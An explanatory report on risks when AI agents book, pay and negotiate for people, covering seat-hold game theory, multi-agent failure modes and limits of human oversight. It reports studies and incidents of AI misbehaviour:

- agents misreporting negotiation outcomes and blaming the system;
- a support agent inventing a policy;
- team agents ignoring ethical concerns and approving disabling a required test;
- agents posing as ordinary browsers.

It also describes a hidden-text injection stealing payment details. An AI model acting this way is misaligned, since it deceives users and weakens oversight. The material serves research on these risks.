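# Risks from interactions between AI agents that book, pay and act for people

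## How an AI agent books and pays for a flight, and which other agents it affects

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as websites, booking systems and payment services. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, explained to Tufts Now how agents differ from older assistants, using a holiday in the Canadian Rockies as an example. An older assistant plans the itinerary, while an agent also books the flights and rooms, monitors the weather, and may reroute the traveller when a storm approaches. The person or organisation that an agent acts for is called its principal, a term from the law of agency.

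Agents acting for different principals increasingly use the same websites, seats and payment networks. A situation in which they affect one another is called a multi-principal setting. Agents interact directly when they exchange messages, offers or payments, as when a traveller's agent asks a hotel's agent for a discount. They interact indirectly when they affect each other only through something they share, such as seats, prices or a waiting list. For example, two agents that never communicate can still compete for the last seat on a plane. Both kinds of interaction can cause harm, even when every agent does what its principal asked. An ordinary flight booking includes most of the points where this can happen.

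### Search and comparison

Suppose a traveller in Vienna types "get me to Lisbon on Friday for under 300 euros". The agent's model receives this request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the fields it needs. The model only produces text, so it cannot contact an airline by itself. When that text is a tool call, such as a flight search with an origin, a destination, a date and a maximum price, the software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then produces the next call, and this loop continues until it produces a message that reports the ticket or asks the traveller a question.

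The request leaves a lot open, such as whether she needs a return flight and whether the 300 euros include a suitcase. The agent can ask her, look up her stored preferences, or guess. Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, reports a conversation about this problem with Travelport, a company that connects airlines and hotels to travel agencies, and its partner Cognizant. Cognizant's Nambi Palanivelu said that a model can reason and recommend, but "the system of record has to commit", meaning that the reservation exists only once the airline's or hotel's own database contains it, with exact dates and conditions.

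An AI agent can access flights in two ways, through a programming interface or through an ordinary web page. A programming interface lets one program request data from another in a fixed format. Sabre, which distributes airline and hotel inventory to sellers, opened one for agents in September 2025, according to its *MCP Is the New NDC*. Sabre's interface uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to AI models. On a web page, a browser agent takes in the page as text or as a screenshot, and software turns the model's output into clicks and keystrokes.

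The consultancy Bain tested whether AI tools could book flights on the websites of several large European and North American airlines and two online travel agencies. No tool could reliably reach the payment page, which Bain counted as success. Browser agents got stuck on date pickers and fare selectors, looping for 10 to 20 minutes before they gave up. CAPTCHAs, two-factor logins and session time-outs ended many other attempts. Models have improved quickly, so the looping may already be rarer, but better models will not necessarily get past the CAPTCHAs and logins, which website owners installed to stop automated visitors.

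During the search, the agent finds fares that the airline's pricing system has set using factors such as the number of seats left, the time to departure and expected demand. Much of this pricing software is older optimisation software, not an AI agent as defined above. But it acts for the airline rather than the traveller, and the fare it offers the next traveller can depend on what this one books.

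Suppose the search returns a direct flight at 270 euros and a connection at 240. Adding a suitcase to the direct flight costs 45 euros, which puts it over budget. The model has to make such offers comparable before it can rank them, and the ranking also depends on where the agent looked. In a separate test, Bain gave three large language models 60 prompts about flights in the main markets of three big European airlines. The models went directly to airline websites only about 5% of the time, and they frequently directed users to an online travel agency even when the airline was a first choice. Bain attributes this to the agencies publishing cleaner data, which agents can process more easily. If that is right, a seller's data format partly determines which flights a traveller sees.

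The seller may also have its own agent. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes an existing example of this direct interaction in shopping. When a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini assistant, Walmart's agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. An airline's agent could similarly answer the Lisbon request with a counter-offer, perhaps a later flight with the suitcase included.

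### Holding a seat and paying for it

Some sellers let a customer hold a seat, taking it off sale for a limited time while she decides. An agent with the right interface can do this with one more tool call. Such interfaces are still far from universal, and Travelport writes that conversational AI tends to fail when a traveller wants to book, hold, change or service a trip. Where holds do work, they are the first point at which the agent clearly affects strangers, because every other traveller's agent that searches the same flight finds one seat fewer, and perhaps a higher fare, with no indication of why.

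Payment brings in more parties. On 12 November 2026 Travelport, the start-up Booked AI, the payments company Basis Theory and Mastercard announced a live purchase that shows the sequence well. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Booked AI's agent fetched live offers from a large airline through Travelport.
2. The user checked the flight and fare in a conversation, then approved the specific booking and the amount.
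3. Mastercard's system supplied a token, a stand-in for the card number. The number itself stayed in Basis Theory's vault, so the agent never had it.
4. The payment system compared the transaction with what the user had approved. A mismatch would have stopped the payment.
5. Travelport's and the airline's own systems made the booking and issued the ticket.

Any further purchase would have needed new approval from the cardholder. The companies called the transaction a demonstration. They did not name the airline or give a price or public launch date.

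In an ordinary purchase, the agent's payment has to pass a fraud check, which scores it for signs of theft. An authorised agent can look much like a thief's bot, since both are software using someone else's card. *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, predicts that without an accepted proof of authorisation, merchants will apply their existing fraud scoring and bot detection, and so block such transactions. Payment networks and technology companies have proposed signed records of permission as that proof. The platform that takes the money may also use AI. Booking.com's software picks a payment route based on the card issuer's location, the currency, the size of the purchase and the receiving bank, according to PYMNTS's *When AI Becomes the Travel Agent, Who Owns the Journey?*.

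Flight payments already fail often when people make them. In *How shopping and paying for travel is changing*, Hoyles presents figures from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, showing that one in four passengers reported a recent card decline when buying a ticket. Almost one in four of those passengers bought their travel elsewhere or did not complete the purchase. When an agent's payment is declined, it has to repeat the booking steps. If it placed a hold first, the seat stays off sale in the meantime.

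### Changes and refunds

The traveller then asks to fly on Saturday instead. As Hoyles points out, this one request may require the airline to change the flight, move the seat and the bag, recalculate the price, and then collect more money or issue a refund. Much of this information is kept in separate records. For example, two people on a connecting trip from Geneva to New York, with paid seats on all their flights, receive a total of 11 reference numbers. If an agent changes the flight but misses the bag, the traveller will have paid for a suitcase on the wrong day.

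Mills reports that Andrew Jordan, Travelport's chief technology officer, named delayed and rerouted flights as the hardest part of servicing trips with AI. Such disruptions also affect many travellers at once. When an airline cancels a flight, every passenger's agent may start looking for one of the limited seats on later flights within the same minute.

If the agent buys the wrong ticket, the traveller may ask her bank to reverse the payment. US law caps a cardholder's loss on an unauthorised transaction, typically at $50 for a credit card, and the bank that issued the card generally bears the cost at first. The card networks' rules let the bank pass the loss on towards the merchant unless the merchant shows that the customer authorised the purchase. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine treat authorisation as an open problem when an agent made the payment. Under agency law, an agent binds its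 principal when it acts within the authority the principal gave it, but courts have not yet applied that principle to autonomous AI. The traveller and the airline could reasonably disagree about whether "under 300 euros" authorised a 270-euro ticket plus a 45-euro bag.

### Ten travellers, ten seats

Seat holds show how agents can produce a bad result without any of them making a mistake. Suppose ten travellers each want a seat on a flight with exactly ten left, and holds are free. Each traveller's agent can hold one seat, or hold two so that the traveller can choose later between, say, a window and an aisle. The agents place their holds one after another in random order, and an agent that finds only one seat left holds it.

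Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, describes how good an outcome is for each party by a number, the payoff. Let a seat be worth 100 points to a traveller, a spare seat to choose from another 5, and no seat 0. (The numbers are invented, and only their order of size matters much.)

If every agent holds one seat, all ten travellers fly and each gets a payoff of 100. If every agent holds two, the first five agents take all ten seats and the other five report that the flight is full. Five travellers get 105 and five get 0. Before the order is known, each traveller's expected payoff is 52.5.

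Would an agent do better by holding only one? The table gives one agent's expected payoff for each choice.

| | This agent holds one seat | This agent holds two seats |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine hold one each | 100 | 104.5 |
| The other nine try to hold two each | 50 | 52.5 |

In the second row, the nine other agents each try to hold two seats, so an agent finds a seat only if it is among the first five in the queue, a chance of one in two. Holding one seat instead of two does not improve that chance and gives up the 5 points for the spare, so the agent's expected payoff drops from 52.5 to 50. The seat it leaves goes to the next agent in the queue, which acts for a different principal.

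When every agent holds two, then, none can gain by holding fewer. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. The better arrangement, in which every agent holds one, is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to two gains 4.5 points on average, as the first row shows. It gets the spare unless it comes last. Holding two is the better choice whatever mixture of ones and twos the others choose, so an agent that serves its principal faithfully will hold two.

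The five spare seats go back on sale once the first five travellers have chosen. If the other five have by then booked another flight or given up on Lisbon, the plane leaves with five empty seats. The ten travellers then have 525 points in total instead of a possible 1,000, and the airline loses five fares.

The result depends on the holds being free. If the second hold cost 6 points, slightly more than the spare is worth, holding one seat would be the better choice in both rows. Real sellers can also limit how many seats one customer may hold, or for how long. People can hoard seats too, but it takes them time and attention, while an agent needs almost no effort to place a spare hold on every flight that might suit.

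### How far such agents are in use in late 2026

Several companies now offer agents that book as well as search. In September 2026, Booking.com introduced Lola, an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*). In July, American Express Global Business Travel launched an integration that lets Anthropic's assistant Claude book business trips (PYMNTS, 2026, *Amex Lets Claude Book Corporate Travel*). Sabre says nearly 80 customers, including Virgin Australia, are piloting its MCP server or running it in production, and it has apps live inside ChatGPT and Claude. The customer count comes from a press release that also attacks Sabre's competitors, and it does not separate pilots from production use.

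Other companies restrict outside agents. On 11 November United Airlines announced restrictions on unauthorised third-party agents, covering its own website and app as well as travel agencies and aggregators. Corry (2026) reports in *United Airlines bans third-party AI bots from booking flights* that travellers may still use AI to search and compare, but a human must complete checkout and check-in. Corry calls United the first major US carrier with such a policy. United Airlines gives its reasons in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026): exposed passwords, unintended purchases, and safety rules that require a human to confirm at check-in that the bags contain no banned substances. United also sells through its own app, so it has a commercial reason to keep customers there.

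Retailers are similarly divided over how much to let outside agents do. According to PYMNTS, Amazon blocks them while it builds its own. Tapestry, which owns Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases.

It is hard to tell how many purchases agents make. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) explains that retailers can see agents visiting their sites but cannot connect those visits to sales, because a shopper may find a shop through an agent and then buy somewhere else.

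IATA found that 49% of travellers had used AI to plan travel, 21% to search for flights to a specific destination and 19% to find the cheapest flights, according to ATC News' *IATA’s 2026 Global Passenger Survey* (2026). Hoyles's slides describe the same 49% as "planning or booking", so the figure does not measure how many travellers let an AI book.

People are less willing to let AI handle their payments than to use it for other tasks. *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a Harris Poll survey of 2,065 US consumers, conducted for Visa, in which 72% had used an AI assistant but only 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) covers a survey of 2,026 US adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON. It found that 68% used an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task, but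 50% were uncomfortable with one using their card details even for a purchase they had requested. SEON's 68% seems high, given that only 72% of Visa's respondents had ever used an AI assistant. Many of SEON's respondents were probably thinking of ordinary chatbots.

Visa and SEON both sell products meant to reduce distrust, so their figures warrant some caution. Still, the two surveys used different questions and different respondents, and both found a lot of reluctance. In SEON's survey, 65% of Boomers were uncomfortable with an agent using their card, compared with 34% of Millennials.

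## Why agents that are safe alone can cause harm together

The agents that competed for seats in the previous section would each pass an ordinary safety test. Each one follows its traveller's instructions and breaks no rule, and half the travellers still end up without a seat. Much of the research on interacting agents starts from this gap between the single agent and the group. The central argument runs as follows:

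1. Developers test each agent alone, and each agent serves its own principal.
2. What each principal gets depends partly on what other agents do.
3. Tests of a single agent do not measure that dependence.
4. Therefore, passing those tests does not show that a population of agents is safe.

This conclusion is fairly modest, since it leaves open whether populations of agents are dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also makes a stronger claim, that capable agents may produce disastrous outcomes together even when they act on their principals' values and have very similar objectives. This claim does not indicate how often such outcomes would occur.

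### How well the premises hold up

In 2025, developers mostly tested agents alone. Hammond and colleagues wrote that companies build and test AI systems in isolation, and Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, found few evaluations of how agents perform among other agents. Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI give part of the reason in an essay. AI companies already check an agent's planned actions and monitor it for moments when a human should step in. But testing how agents interact takes agents from several companies, and the SIPRI researchers found no framework that requires or enables companies to run such tests. Researchers have since begun to test teams of agents, but the main studies use copies of one model working for one principal, so much of the gap SIPRI described remains.

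Where seats, rooms or tables are limited, one agent's booking obviously affects the people other agents act for. A test of a single agent would miss such effects, as a small experiment by Hammond and colleagues illustrates. They trained one copy of the older model GPT-3.5 on the US convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The failure rate was high because the researchers gave the copies incompatible rules on purpose. But each rule works where everyone follows it, so a test of either copy among drivers with the same convention would have found nothing wrong.

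A developer could add simulated agents to the test, but the score would then depend on which agents the developer chose. For example, an agent that holds one seat does twice as well among agents that each hold one seat as it does among agents that each hold two.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, applies similar reasoning to what agents can do. In its example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a lead agent writes the report. Together they can produce a financial analysis that none could produce alone. The paper suggests that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, might first appear as such a "patchwork", with no clear moment of arrival. It proposes four layers of defence: the design of the market in which agents trade, minimum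 safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole system, and regulation. Tests of single agents belong mainly to the second layer.

The paper is about future networks of agents. Single models have become much more capable since it appeared, so general ability is now less likely to emerge first from a network of agents. The case for monitoring the whole system does not depend on where general ability emerges first.

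### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives agree. This gives three failure modes. (The booking examples in both tables are illustrations, not reported incidents.)

| Failure mode | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to act together. | A couple's two agents each book a room for the same holiday, and the couple pays for both. |
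| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for all of them. | Diners' agents reserve tables all over town, and some diners find nothing while tables stand empty. |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where they are meant to compete, at the expense of others. | Two hotels' pricing agents stop undercutting each other, and guests pay more. |

Agents have "the same goal" here only if they rank all outcomes identically, as the couple's agents do. Two agents that each want the last seat for their own traveller have similar goals, but not the same one.

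Conflict here has a broader meaning than usual, covering any outcome among agents with partly overlapping goals where at least one could have gained without another losing. Such outcomes are not on the Pareto frontier. For example, it is a conflict if a restaurant table stays empty when a diner wanted it, even if no one was hostile. Competition for the last seat doesn't count if someone gets the seat and nothing is wasted, even though the loser is disappointed.

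The seven risk factors are mechanisms that can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to miscoordination, deception or conflict. | A traveller's agent rejects a hotel's offer because it cannot tell whether the hotel is nearly full. |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their connections changes how the whole group behaves. | A booking platform renames one data field, and thousands of agents stop finding an airline's fares. |
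| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of developers and users, favours undesirable behaviour. | Users keep the assistant that most often gets them a table, which is the one that reserves the most tables. |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops. | Fares rise, agents rush to book before they rise further, and pricing software raises them again. |
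| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, so they miss deals that would help both sides. | Two agents would each release a spare room if the other did so too, but neither can guarantee it. |
| Emergent agency | Harmless systems combine into a group with new goals or abilities. | Agents that search, buy and resell end up working together as a ticket tout. |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new ways to attack and new things to attack. | Hidden text on a hotel's page makes an agent send payment details to a thief and pass the text on to other agents. |

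Hammond and colleagues say that this list is incomplete and that the factors overlap. Some factors also have more evidence behind them than others. Feedback loops have been documented for years. In 2011, for example, two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other and drove the price of a biology textbook up to $24 million. Emergent agency is the only factor for which Hammond and colleagues have no case study, and they call their discussion of it speculative.

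### Where the categories blur

Two colleagues want to take the same train to a meeting. One prefers nine o'clock and the other eleven, but both would be happy to travel together at ten. Their agents cannot contact each other, so one books the nine o'clock train and the other the eleven o'clock. This is a conflict by definition, because the colleagues had different aims and both did worse than they could have, but it looks much more like miscoordination. A single message would have been enough to settle on the ten o'clock train, and neither agent could then have gained by switching, because its user would have travelled alone.

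Letting agents message each other would not stop them from holding spare seats, because each could still gain by breaking any agreement they made. The choice of remedy therefore depends more on whether someone can gain by leaving the better arrangement than on whether everyone's aims are identical. Hammond and colleagues allow for this by treating nearly identical aims as miscoordination. Their example is two self-driving cars, which would both lose far more from a crash than either could gain by overtaking.

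Whether coordination between agents counts as collusion also depends on where people think competition is desirable. If forty travellers' agents jointly demand a discount from a hotel, the travellers will probably call it a group booking, but the hotel may see buyers who have stopped competing for its rooms.

### Markets and rules already handle some of these problems

People caused all of these problems long before AI agents did. Restaurants charge deposits because people reserve tables they do not use, and governments enforce competition law because people fix prices with competitors. The same measures might also work for agents.

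According to Hadfield and Koh, a market can absorb the mistakes of agents that buy for people when it is large enough that each buyer barely affects the price, and when the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Suppose 10,000 agents each misjudge the value of a hotel room by about 20 euros, some too high and some too low. If the mistakes are independent, the average error is only about 20 cents. If all the agents run on one model and make the same mistake, the average error stays at 20 euros. This is a serious limit because Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many agents.

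Agents that are safe alone may also cause harm together because they act so fast. Many rules work only because people are slow and few in number. Hammond and colleagues point out that an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user decide later. Restaurants that never needed deposits might then need them.

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes, partly because fast trading algorithms exploited temporary imbalances in the market. Later studies concluded that the algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The response included a temporary halt in trading, which shows that rules can work at machine speed if someone has prepared them in advance.

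For ordinary bookings, the speed of agents seems to be a problem mainly until businesses adapt. Restaurants can introduce deposits, and airlines can charge for holds or limit them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tiny charges on interactions between agents to discourage them from flooding each other with requests or offers. They also warn that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. Competition alone would then make the problem worse, so they suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more.

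The objection is partly right, but testing agents one at a time is still not enough. If deposits and trading halts keep a population of agents safe, someone has to check that these safeguards still work once agents are using the market.

### Better prediction does not remove conflicting interests

Capable agents could quite plausibly avoid miscoordination by anticipating what the others will do. If all the agents want the same outcome and can communicate, one can announce its plan and the rest can follow, since none of them has a reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI improves.

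They do not expect the same for conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may even make worse. An agent that perfectly predicts that everyone else will hold two seats still does best by holding two.

Private information creates a similar problem in bargaining. For example, a hotel has an empty room that costs 40 euros to prepare. A traveller is willing to pay either 60 or 100 euros, and the hotel's agent considers both equally likely. The agent can make one final offer. If it asks for 60, it always sells the room and the hotel earns 20. If it asks for 100, it sells the room half the time and the hotel earns 60 when it does, or 30 on average. So it asks for 100, and half the time the room stays empty, although a price of 50 would have left both sides better off.

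The hotel's agent made no mistake. It could do better if it knew the traveller's limit, but a traveller willing to pay 100 has an incentive to claim a limit of 60. Hammond and colleagues cite the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, who showed that bargaining cannot guarantee efficient trade when buyer and seller each know only their own valuation.

Still, AI agents may have ways to cooperate that people lack. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that can read one another's source code. An agent could then promise to cooperate only if the other's code contains the same promise, which in theory makes cooperation stable even in a single encounter. According to Hammond and colleagues, mutual code-reading had not found a practical application by 2025. Copies of one model might also cooperate because each reasons that the other will probably make the same choice. Using the same model could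 therefore reduce conflict between agents, but it also makes their mistakes more correlated and could help sellers' agents collude.

Cooperation also depends on more than capability. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, described by Hammond and colleagues, populations of agents played a repeated cooperation game, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Agents based on Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Those based on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those based on Gemini were often below 60%, although the models had similar capabilities at the start. These are old models, and their successors may rank differently, but the results suggest that better predictions about other agents will not by themselves produce cooperation.

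### The possible gains from cheaper bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people could negotiate their way out of many conflicts. But finding a partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing them take time and effort, which economists call transaction costs. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could make markets more efficient by lowering the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. In slides for the same work, Horton and colleagues (2025) say that many transaction costs are labour costs, which advanced AI may reduce radically.

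Agents could take over everyday tasks that most people find tedious and often put off. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* mentions agents that switch a customer's mobile phone carrier, negotiate a discount with an internet provider, or check that the customer has enough insurance. Shahidi and colleagues add that cheaper ways to verify identity, learn preferences and enforce contracts would allow kinds of markets that are impractical today.

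Because agents can bargain with little effort, they could even repair some of the damage they cause. If one diner has a spare reservation worth 5 euros to him and another would pay 40 for it, their agents can agree on any price in between and both diners gain. Without agents, the two would probably never find each other. But reservations then have a resale value, which gives agents a new reason to book as many as possible.

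Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare, and they say the net effect on welfare is an empirical question.

Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Liang as a further reason for caution. In the model, AI "clones" search for partners among an unlimited number of other clones, but represent their users slightly inaccurately. When a good match depends on many characteristics, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by relying on their clones. This result probably matters less for booking a standard hotel room, which involves fewer characteristics.

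The other reason is that each user has an incentive to choose a tougher agent, because a negotiator who is less eager to agree often gets a better deal. If everyone does this, many deals that would have benefited both sides may fail.

The possible gains are a good reason not to ban interactions between agents, since a blanket ban would also block useful trades. The argument about testing still holds, because a market can become more efficient on average while some of its users are harmed in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal.

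### Teams of agents that work for one principal

The agents discussed so far act for different people, but many companies use a team of agents that all work for one principal, with one agent dividing the task among the others. Two studies from 2026 found that these teams can act less safely than a single agent based on the same model. The agents in such a team have no opposing interests, so any harm they cause must come from something else, such as how they divide the work.

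*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten consulting tasks and two software tasks in which profit or cost conflicted with ethics. One task, based on a real case of discriminatory lending, involved a regional bank that wanted to increase its profits. Another AI model rated each consulting proposal from 1 to 7 against principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude.

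Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents produced better business proposals than single agents but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, but 2.27 points remained without the refusals. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical. The transcripts suggest that teams scored lower because agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics, and because colleagues ignored agents who raised concerns by email and later left them out of the conversation.

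The gap varied a lot between models. With Claude Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared on the consulting tasks and on one of the two software tasks, but stayed the same on the other. Shen and colleagues found no overall gap for the two OpenAI models they tested.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined the causes more closely with five Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to compromise. Either a single agent did the whole job or a project manager divided it among eight coding agents.

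A more capable model does not reliably make a safer team, and the result on one task does not predict the result on another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weakest models. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

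Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did. After the researchers controlled for these three behaviours statistically, the average gap fell from 24 points to 4. The AI model that labelled the behaviours was given the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours explained much less.

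Group chats and agents' reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it.

Larger teams can also pressure an agent into actions it would otherwise refuse. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that leading models passed at least 93% of tests on resisting unsafe pressure and on reporting misconduct. But in one software task, a teammate asked the model to approve switching off a required test. Models approved about twice as often when other teammates supported the request, though Astra, Sol and Argon never did. Adding more supporters made little further difference.

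These studies give more reason not to rely on tests of single agents, since even agents with a common goal behaved differently in a group. Their best remedy, a safety lead, works because one principal can give it authority over the whole team. That makes it hard to use with agents that act for different people. Ten travellers' agents have no common principal, so an airline, a booking platform or a regulator would have to take on that role, and the airline and the platform also have money at stake.

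## Why people may not see what their agents do to one another

An airline or a platform can step in only if someone notices that something is wrong, and travellers may have little to report. In the seat-holding example, five of the ten travellers hear from their agents that the flight is full. This is true, and flights fill up every day, so the five cannot tell that other agents held half the seats as spares.

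The effects agents have on one another can stay hidden for several reasons, which need different remedies. A complete transcript of every message, tool call and result that an agent sent or received would help a user who was away at the time. It would do little to reveal harm to other people's bookings, or a better deal that never took place.

### The exchange happens while the user is away

Suppose a traveller asks her agent to find a hotel in Lisbon and goes to bed. The agent exchanges offers with the agents of twelve hotels, and in the morning she has a room. Even if she had stayed up, the exchange may have been too quick for her to follow, lasting only seconds. As *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out, a continuously running agent acts between the moments when people look, so it may have made the most important choice while nobody was watching.

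*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 reported incidents in which the interaction between a person and an AI system broke down. In 38 of them, users could not tell what the system was doing, had done or was about to do. For example, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos had disappeared. Because the cases come from public reports, they do not show how common the problem is. Failures that nobody sees are also less likely to be reported.

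With a transcript, the traveller could see in the morning what her agent had offered and accepted, but by then it might be too late to cancel. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, suggest a cooling-off period before such deals become final.

She would also have to spot the mistake, which is harder than it sounds. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 participants, on how people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser. When one participant was ordering a pizza and side dishes, the agent's log listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster, but it did not make their final judgments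 meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, it left them more confident that the agent was right.

Another small study, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), similarly found that 36 people doing programming tasks were often highly confident while missing defects that the agent's output did not make obvious.

### What changes when the user takes part

The user could instead approve the agent's actions one by one, but people often approve actions they shouldn't. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who received approval requests while the agent worked allowed 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people get used to the requests and stop reading them. It also cites measurements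 by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted their agents more often, so they may have been watching differently.

A user's involvement also affects the agent. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared negotiations with and without a user in seven games, such as agreeing on the price of a bicycle or dividing camping supplies. Without a user, both agents worked from written descriptions of what their side wanted. With a user, one agent received guidance at the start, could ask the user questions during the negotiation, and needed the user's consent for the final deal. The user could not see the messages between the agents.

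The researchers ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using the same model on both sides. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. The table shows the averages, including those for two variants in which the user took a smaller part.

| The user's part in the negotiation | Change in payout | Misconduct towards the user | Misconduct towards the other side |
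|---|---|---|---|
| No user | – | – | 2.6% |
| Always leaves the decision to the agent | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Gives guidance only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

Misconduct towards the user meant misreporting the negotiation, claiming an action the agent had not taken, or inventing time pressure. In one game, an agent reported an offer of two hats and a ball, and the simulated user approved it, but the real offer contained only the hats. The agent recognised the mistake in its private reasoning, then blamed the system in its next message to the user.

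The 14.3% figure has no baseline, because an agent cannot mislead a user who is not there. It also ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model. Without Haiku, the average would be about 9%. The increase in misconduct towards the other side is a fairer comparison, and longer negotiations explained only about a third of it. Real people may also behave differently from simulated users.

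Pan and colleagues tested the transcript idea with four of the models by letting the user read the messages between the agents. This did not reduce misconduct towards the user (13.9%, compared with 13.4% without the transcript), and payouts hardly changed. A careful person might still use a transcript to catch a false report.

Removing the final consent step reduced misconduct towards the user to 4.3%. This suggests that many false reports occurred when the agent presented a deal for approval, which is when the user relies on its summary. In Travelport's demonstration, the payment system compared the transaction with what the user had approved. That check would probably catch a wrong price or date, but it would not catch a false claim that the hotel had refused to lower its price.

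### The other side may not be recognisable as an agent

An agent sends the same friendly email to forty guesthouses, asking for 10% off a three-night stay. The owner of one small guesthouse agrees because she thinks a family is hesitating over the price. If she had known that an agent wrote the email and sent it to so many others, she might have refused or asked for a deposit.

Conversely, people may not know that they are dealing with an AI or what role it has. Wang and colleagues found 88 such incidents. In one, an AI support agent at the software company Cursor replied to customers as "Sam". It blamed a login bug on a company policy that did not exist, and customers took this as an official statement.

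The AI Agent Index is the best overview of what developers disclose. Its latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The team searched public documents and asked the developers for corrections. For 21 of the 30 agents, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Only seven agents had published, stable technical details that a website could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, often from residential internet addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from.

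Developers have a reason to keep their agents hard to recognise, since companies such as United and Amazon restrict outside agents. The AI Agent Index website notes that the web has no established standards for how agents should behave.

The Index also shows how little users and researchers can learn about the agents. Ten of the 30 provided a detailed record of their actions and six showed only a summary of their reasoning, which means many users did not get a complete transcript. Of 240 safety entries (eight for each agent), 135 were empty because the researchers found no public information. The developers may still have done safety work in those areas, and some of these products have probably changed since.

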